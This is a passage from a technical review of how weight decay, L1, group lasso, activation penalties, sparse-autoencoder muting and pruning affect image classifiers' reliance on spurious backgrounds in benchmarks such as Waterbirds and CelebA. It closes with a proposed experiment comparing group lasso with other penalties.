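It also complicates the comparison with Izmailov and colleagues, who kept the learning rate schedule fixed, starting at 0.003. Their largest λ was 100 times smaller than the strong 2019 setting, but at the start of training it shrank the weights three times as fast per step. Which study used stronger decay depends on whether we compare the penalised objectives or how fast the weights shrink. In a network with batch normalisation, decay acts partly by changing the effective step size, so λ alone does not fully describe its effect.

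Many of the best reported results use early stopping, which selects the model from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives Izmailov and colleagues' worst-group accuracies before and after last-layer retraining, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Training method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
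| ERM | 69 | 91 | 44 | 89 |
| Reweighting, full training | 68 | 91 | 49 | 85 |
| Reweighting, early stopping | 77 | 91 | 84 | 90 |
| Group DRO, full training | 69 | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 91 | 90 | 91 | 91 |

Early stopping improved the networks by 9 to 35 points before retraining but by at most 5 points afterward, so, like mild decay, it seems to act mainly on the final layer. When a study reports only the best pass for each λ, a λ that seems to work well may only have made it easier to stop at a good moment.

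The ResNet-50 used in the Waterbirds experiments was pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new final layer to an ImageNet ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and it reached 88.2% accuracy in the worst group. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. With ConvNeXt Large, a larger network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet, accuracy was 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

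Fine-tuning could therefore add only a few points, so weight decay had little room to improve the features. The finding that decay hardly affects them may not hold for a network that learns to recognize birds from scratch. Izmailov and colleagues varied the decay only in pretrained networks. They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random starting weights, but its worst-group accuracy after retraining was far from competitive. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

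Sagawa and colleagues chose λ, the stopping time and C using group labels on the validation images. Someone who doesn't know which feature is spurious would have to use average accuracy instead. On CelebA, this would favour the strong penalty for ERM, which raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%.

Group labels are also less useful if the validation set is as skewed as the training set. The balanced Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, of which 133 show waterbirds on land. If it had the same proportions as the training set, it would have about 14. One image would then change the group's measured accuracy by about 7 percentage points, so it would be hard to tell which values of λ work better.

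## L1, group lasso and sparse networks tested under background shift

Most experiments with penalties on Waterbirds vary weight decay. Researchers have compared L1 and L2 directly, but on artificial images where the spurious feature is a colour or a digit. On bird photographs, they have mainly used L1 to refit the final layer of a trained network. No one seems to have tested group lasso on shifted backgrounds.

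### L1 and L2 in the same experiment

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 many times, varying the learning rate, batch size, momentum, and L1 and L2 penalties one at a time. They also tried focal loss, which emphasizes images whose correct label gets a low predicted probability, and a form of sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when changed slightly.

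The comparison used three main datasets. In Colored MNIST, the spurious feature is the digit's colour. Double MNIST images show two digits, and the left one is the label while the right one is spurious. MNIST-CIFAR combines a CIFAR-10 photograph with a spurious digit, and the label is the object in the photograph. The spurious feature disagrees with the label in 2.5% of training images in the first two datasets and 10% in the third. In the test images, it is unrelated to the label.

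Besides test accuracy, Barsbey and colleagues measured prunability. They removed from 10% to 90% of the filters, in steps of 10%, and recorded the share of the original test accuracy that remained. A value near 1 means most filters were unnecessary. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in per cent for each setting, followed by the highest prunability, from their supplement.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST | Prunability, Colored MNIST | Prunability, MNIST-CIFAR | Prunability, Double MNIST |
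|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 72.9–90.3 | 24.7–46.1 | 87.6–95.9 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| L2 | 71.7–89.7 | 24.2–47.1 | 86.8–97.1 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 24.3–47.5 | 88.1–96.4 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| L2 with a high learning rate | 92.2–94.3 | 46.9–48.3 | 96.7–97.8 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 26.0–46.2 | 85.4–96.6 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 25.9–46.4 | 85.6–95.7 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
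| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8 | 25.9–40.4 | 85.0–95.9 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Sharpness-aware training | 68.7–91.0 | 26.3–34.1 | 85.7–95.8 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

The best L1 and L2 networks were about equally accurate, differing by at most 1.2 points. L1 was slightly ahead on Colored MNIST and L2 on the other two datasets. But L1 reached clearly higher prunability on all three. Making more filters removable therefore did not make the networks more robust to the spurious feature.

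The supplement doesn't give the λ used for each value, so the highest accuracy and the highest prunability may come from different networks. The lowest values for both penalties are close to those for a low learning rate, which suggests that the weakest penalties had little effect and stronger ones produced the gains.

Barsbey and colleagues also measured how selectively the channels before the final layer responded to a single class in the test images. The spurious feature is unrelated to the label in those images, so high selectivity indicates that the channels respond to the core feature. On Colored MNIST, selectivity reached 0.86 with L1 and 0.87 with L2, but only 0.64 when they varied the learning rate alone. Varying the learning rate still gave the highest accuracy of the three, so higher selectivity did not always mean higher accuracy.

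L2 helped here, whereas a strong L2 penalty harmed ERM on Waterbirds. This may be because the penalty made it harder for the ResNet-18 to memorise exceptions, while the digits were easy enough to recognise with small weights. The measures also differ, and average accuracy on balanced test images can rise while accuracy on the worst group stays low.

### Large learning rates

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large learning rates help by increasing the exceptions' share of the loss. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious feature and gets the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate quickly increases the size of its scores, which makes these errors more confident. Suppose a two-class batch has 39 ordinary images for each exception, and the class that fits the spurious feature always scores 1 point higher than the other. The exception then contributes about 10% of the loss. If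 all the scores become five times as large, it contributes 95%. Across learning rates, test accuracy correlated strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training, which supports this mechanism but does not prove it.

L2 may partly work in the same way, because weight decay increases the effective step size in a network with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-18. The experiment does not separate this effect from a preference for simpler weights.

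Only the learning rate experiments used natural backgrounds. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, a pretrained image network of a different design, on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% depending on the learning rate, and they report a similar pattern on Waterbirds. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they estimated how much each pixel contributed to the network's prediction, and found that networks trained with higher learning rates relied less on background pixels. These estimates are weaker evidence than replacing the background and checking whether the prediction changes.

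### An L1 penalty on balanced data

In last-layer retraining, L1 selects among channels that the network has already learned. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fitted a new final layer for a ResNet-50 on about 500 balanced Waterbirds images. The network has about four times that many channels, and they chose L1 so that the classifier could drop irrelevant ones.

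This is close to the problem where Ng showed that L1 has an advantage. In the balanced images, the background is unrelated to the label, so a channel that responds only to water is irrelevant. Kirichenko and colleagues also rescaled every channel to the same variance before fitting, so a background channel that had varied strongly had no advantage under the penalty.

They measured the contribution of L1 by leaving it out. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

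| Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 46.9 |
| Refitted on balanced data without L1 | 87.7 | 86.0 |
| Refitted on balanced data with L1 | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Refitting without L1 accounts for about 13 of the 18 points gained on Waterbirds and 39 of the 41 gained on CelebA. L1 adds a useful 5 points on Waterbirds, but only 2 on CelebA. Neither dataset has a comparison with L2, so we can't tell whether the extra gain requires sparsity or whether any penalty would have provided it.

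The earlier example of two mixed channels, h₁ = b + v and h₂ = b − v, shows why the effect of an L1 penalty depends on the data. With skewed data, a penalty with λ = 0.1 removed h₂. With balanced data, both channels have the same average product with the label, and the same penalty gives each a weight of 0.45. The background in the two channels then cancels, leaving a score of 0.9b.

The final classifier is also less sparse than a single L1 fit because it averages ten fits, and a channel drops out only if its weight is zero in all of them. On CelebA, a single fit reached about 85% worst-group accuracy, and averaging three fits reached 88.6%. This gain is consistent with L1 being unstable when inputs are correlated, but it could also arise because averaging lets the classifier use more of the images.

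Refitting can undo much of the harm from weight decay. With the paper's usual data augmentation, raising the decay from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 24.1% before refitting, but only from 92.9% to 88.0% afterwards.

Last-layer retraining can help even when the held-out images are an imbalanced part of the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) also attribute this success primarily to the data, specifically to better group balance in the held-out images.

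Kirichenko and colleagues ran a clearer test on ImageNet-9 by changing the training images while keeping the penalty fixed. They froze an ImageNet ResNet-50 and refitted its final layer with an L2 penalty, since they had enough images to do without L1. They fitted one classifier on the original photographs, one on objects against random backgrounds, and a third on both. They then replaced the backgrounds of test images with other scenes, paintings or plain colours. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases for the first classifier, 92.4% for the second and 93.1% for the third, so training on random backgrounds made predictions less sensitive to the background.

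However, when Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested refitting on medical images, they found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

### Penalties on activations

A penalty can also act on the channels' responses instead of the weights. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic Representation*, arrange the inputs to the final layer in a matrix Φ, which we can picture with one row per image and one column per channel. They minimise

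loss + λ₁ · ‖Φ‖∗ + λ₂ · ‖Φ‖F²

The first penalty uses the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the responses extend along one direction, which may combine many channels. Penalizing this sum affects the singular values as L1 affects weights, so it can remove weak directions completely. The second penalty uses the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squared responses and also the sum of the squared singular values, so the two penalties together resemble the elastic net.

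Wen, Wang and colleagues added an L2 penalty because L1 alone may keep only one of several correlated core features. A network might keep a bird's head but drop its wing, then fail when something hides the head. They illustrate this with linear regression on two correlated, standardised inputs. If the correlation is 0.9 and the unpenalised weights are 0.2 and 0.8, L1 alone removes the weaker input once λ₁ reaches 0.38. With an added L2 penalty of λ₂ = 0.1, the input is removed only once λ₁ reaches 0.65.

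The same argument applies to a background that correlates with a core feature, so the second penalty may preserve the background too. In the simulation, L1 set 68% of the coefficients on spurious features to zero, while the combined penalty set only 56% to zero. The combined penalty also kept more of the coefficients on core features. Its average squared error in a new environment was 11.8, compared with 12.8 for L1, 13.6 for L2 and 63.9 without a penalty. The differences between the three penalties were small relative to the reported standard errors of about 4.

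They then tested the penalties on photographs with a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives test accuracy in per cent under ERM.

| Penalty | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 | 97.1 | 45.0 | 94.8 |
| L2 on the final layer's weights | 78.9 | 89.7 | 44.8 | 95.8 |
| Frobenius norm only | 78.0 | 89.0 | 43.9 | 95.5 |
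| Nuclear norm only | 78.8 | 89.6 | 44.1 | 95.5 |
| Both norms | 79.8 | 89.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 |

On Waterbirds, all four penalties gave nearly the same result. The combination beat ordinary weight decay on the final layer by only 0.9 points of worst-group accuracy, with three runs of each. All four networks lost 7 to 8 points of average accuracy. Wen, Wang and colleagues prove, only for linear regression, that their penalty does little harm to ordinary predictions given enough data.

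The size of the improvement over the baseline is less certain, because the baseline figures came from earlier papers. The new experiments used the same published code and settings, but rerunning the baseline would have shown whether other differences caused part of the 8 to 10 point gain.

The combination did stand out on CelebA, where neither norm helped alone. But as either λ increased, accuracy rose for both blond groups and fell for both groups with other hair colours. The trend reversed when the larger groups were cut to about 1% of their original size. The penalties may therefore have shifted predictions towards the rarer class, which can raise worst-group accuracy without making the network rely less on gender.

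The penalties added less when the training method already balanced the groups. On Waterbirds, the combination raised worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 88.8% with group DRO and from 88.0% to 89.1% with reweighting. The best baseline, a method that starts with balanced data and gradually adds more, improved only from 90.3% to 90.4%.

### Muting units that respond to the background

Another approach uses labels to find the background features and removes only those. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) first train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that maps the channel responses to a larger set of units and then reconstructs the responses from them. They do this instead of removing channels directly because one channel often carries both core and spurious information. An L1 penalty keeps most units near zero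 for any given image, which tends to separate different features into different units.

They then take a few images with known backgrounds and compute how strongly each unit correlates with the spurious feature. They set the 1% of units that correlate most strongly to zero, reconstruct the channel responses and pass them to the original final layer. L1 helps to separate the features, but the method needs the background labels to choose which ones to remove.

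The table compares last-layer retraining with training on a balanced subset by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The column headings give the number of labelled images per group.

| Method | ResNet-50, 25 | ResNet-50, 200 | AlexNet, 25 | AlexNet, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 67.9 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| Muting units | 83.3 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 50.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | 78.4 | 83.4 | 58.4 | 57.0 |
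| Balanced subset | 59.0 | 76.2 | 53.1 | 72.1 |

With the ResNet-50, muting did best when labels were scarce, and retraining matched it when there were 200 images per group. With AlexNet, muting was clearly worse than retraining. The test set had only 100 images per group, so an accuracy of 83% has a sampling error of nearly 4 points. The advantage of 83.3% over 78.4% is therefore uncertain.

Muting worked almost as well for the ResNet-50 when all the labelled images came from one class, reaching 81.8% with 25 waterbirds on water and 25 on land. The method can still distinguish units that respond to water from units that respond to waterbirds, because the bird type stays the same while the background changes. If the sample had the skewed proportions of the training set, units that respond to waterbirds would also correlate with water, so the method might remove them too.

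### Pruned and sparse subnetworks

*Out of Spuriousity* (2024), by Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, takes a trained network and extracts a subnetwork that relies less on spurious features. The method uses no group labels, even for validation. It achieved competitive worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks and outperformed the other methods in the comparison that used no group labels.

The CelebA results suggest that pruning alone is not enough to stop a network from separating images by gender. Representations of test images clustered by gender both in the original network and after pruning with an older method, DCWP. The new subnetwork mixed the genders and had better worst-group accuracy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert also warn that the balanced validation set of Waterbirds may make methods that use its group labels look better than they would be in practice.

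*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) studies single channels by removing them from a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and comparing each group's accuracy before and after. It measures accuracy on the training images because its subject is memorisation. A channel that matters for the few waterbirds on land in training may help the network recognise those birds individually, so the results do not show how removing channels would affect accuracy on new birds with changed backgrounds.

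Barsbey and colleagues give more direct evidence that a prunable network need not be robust. On Double MNIST, a fully connected network had a prunability of at least 0.98 at every learning rate they tried, but its test accuracy never exceeded 72.5%. In the same experiments, a ResNet-18 had a prunability of at most 0.71 and an accuracy of at least 85%. The two networks differ in many ways, but ranking them by prunability would put the less robust one first.

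Sparsity may be a by-product even within one design. As Barsbey and colleagues increased the learning rate, accuracy and prunability began to rise before the responses became sparser. They conclude that sparse responses are probably a later effect of large learning rates rather than the cause of the better accuracy.

### The missing test of group lasso

No published experiment seems to compare group lasso with L1 and weight decay on images with shifted backgrounds. Researchers such as Scardapane and colleagues have mainly used group lasso to make networks smaller, and *Hierarchical Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also presents it for that purpose. We cannot tell from their results whether the removed channels responded to backgrounds.

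A suitable experiment would train the same convolutional network without a penalty and with each of L1, L2, group lasso on filters, and group lasso on input channels. It would use proximal steps for L1 and group lasso, which set weights exactly to zero, so no cut-off would be needed. The penalty strength λ would range from zero to a value at which the network could no longer fit the training images. The learning rate would need separate tuning for each penalty, with the same number of trials, because a fixed rate could favour one of them.

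The training sets would differ only in how well the background predicts the label. Kirichenko and colleagues have made versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of images. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. When tested on birds against a plain grey background, the same networks scored about 94% in all three cases. The 50% version would test whether a penalty removes an irrelevant background, and the others would test what it does to a spurious one. Repeating the 50% and 95% runs with a loss that balances the groups would show whether group lasso, like L2, needs such a loss to help the worst group. The 100% runs couldn't be repeated this way because two of the groups have no training images.

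The main measurement would be how often the prediction changes when the experimenter replaces the background but keeps the bird. Secondary measurements would be worst-group accuracy and the number of inactive channels. Refitting the final layer on balanced data, once to predict the bird and once to predict the background, would show which information remained. If group lasso removed half of the channels but the rest still predicted the background perfectly, the network would be smaller but would still contain the spurious feature. The comparison should also match the penalties on ordinary accuracy, since a network that has become worse at everything may also respond less to backgrounds.

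Waterbirds is probably too small for this experiment. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on it from random weights, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the final layer raised it only to 53.9%. Starting from a pretrained network would avoid this problem, but the penalties would then mostly affect which existing channels the network keeps. Testing whether group lasso prevents a network from learning background channels would require a larger dataset with the same control over backgrounds.
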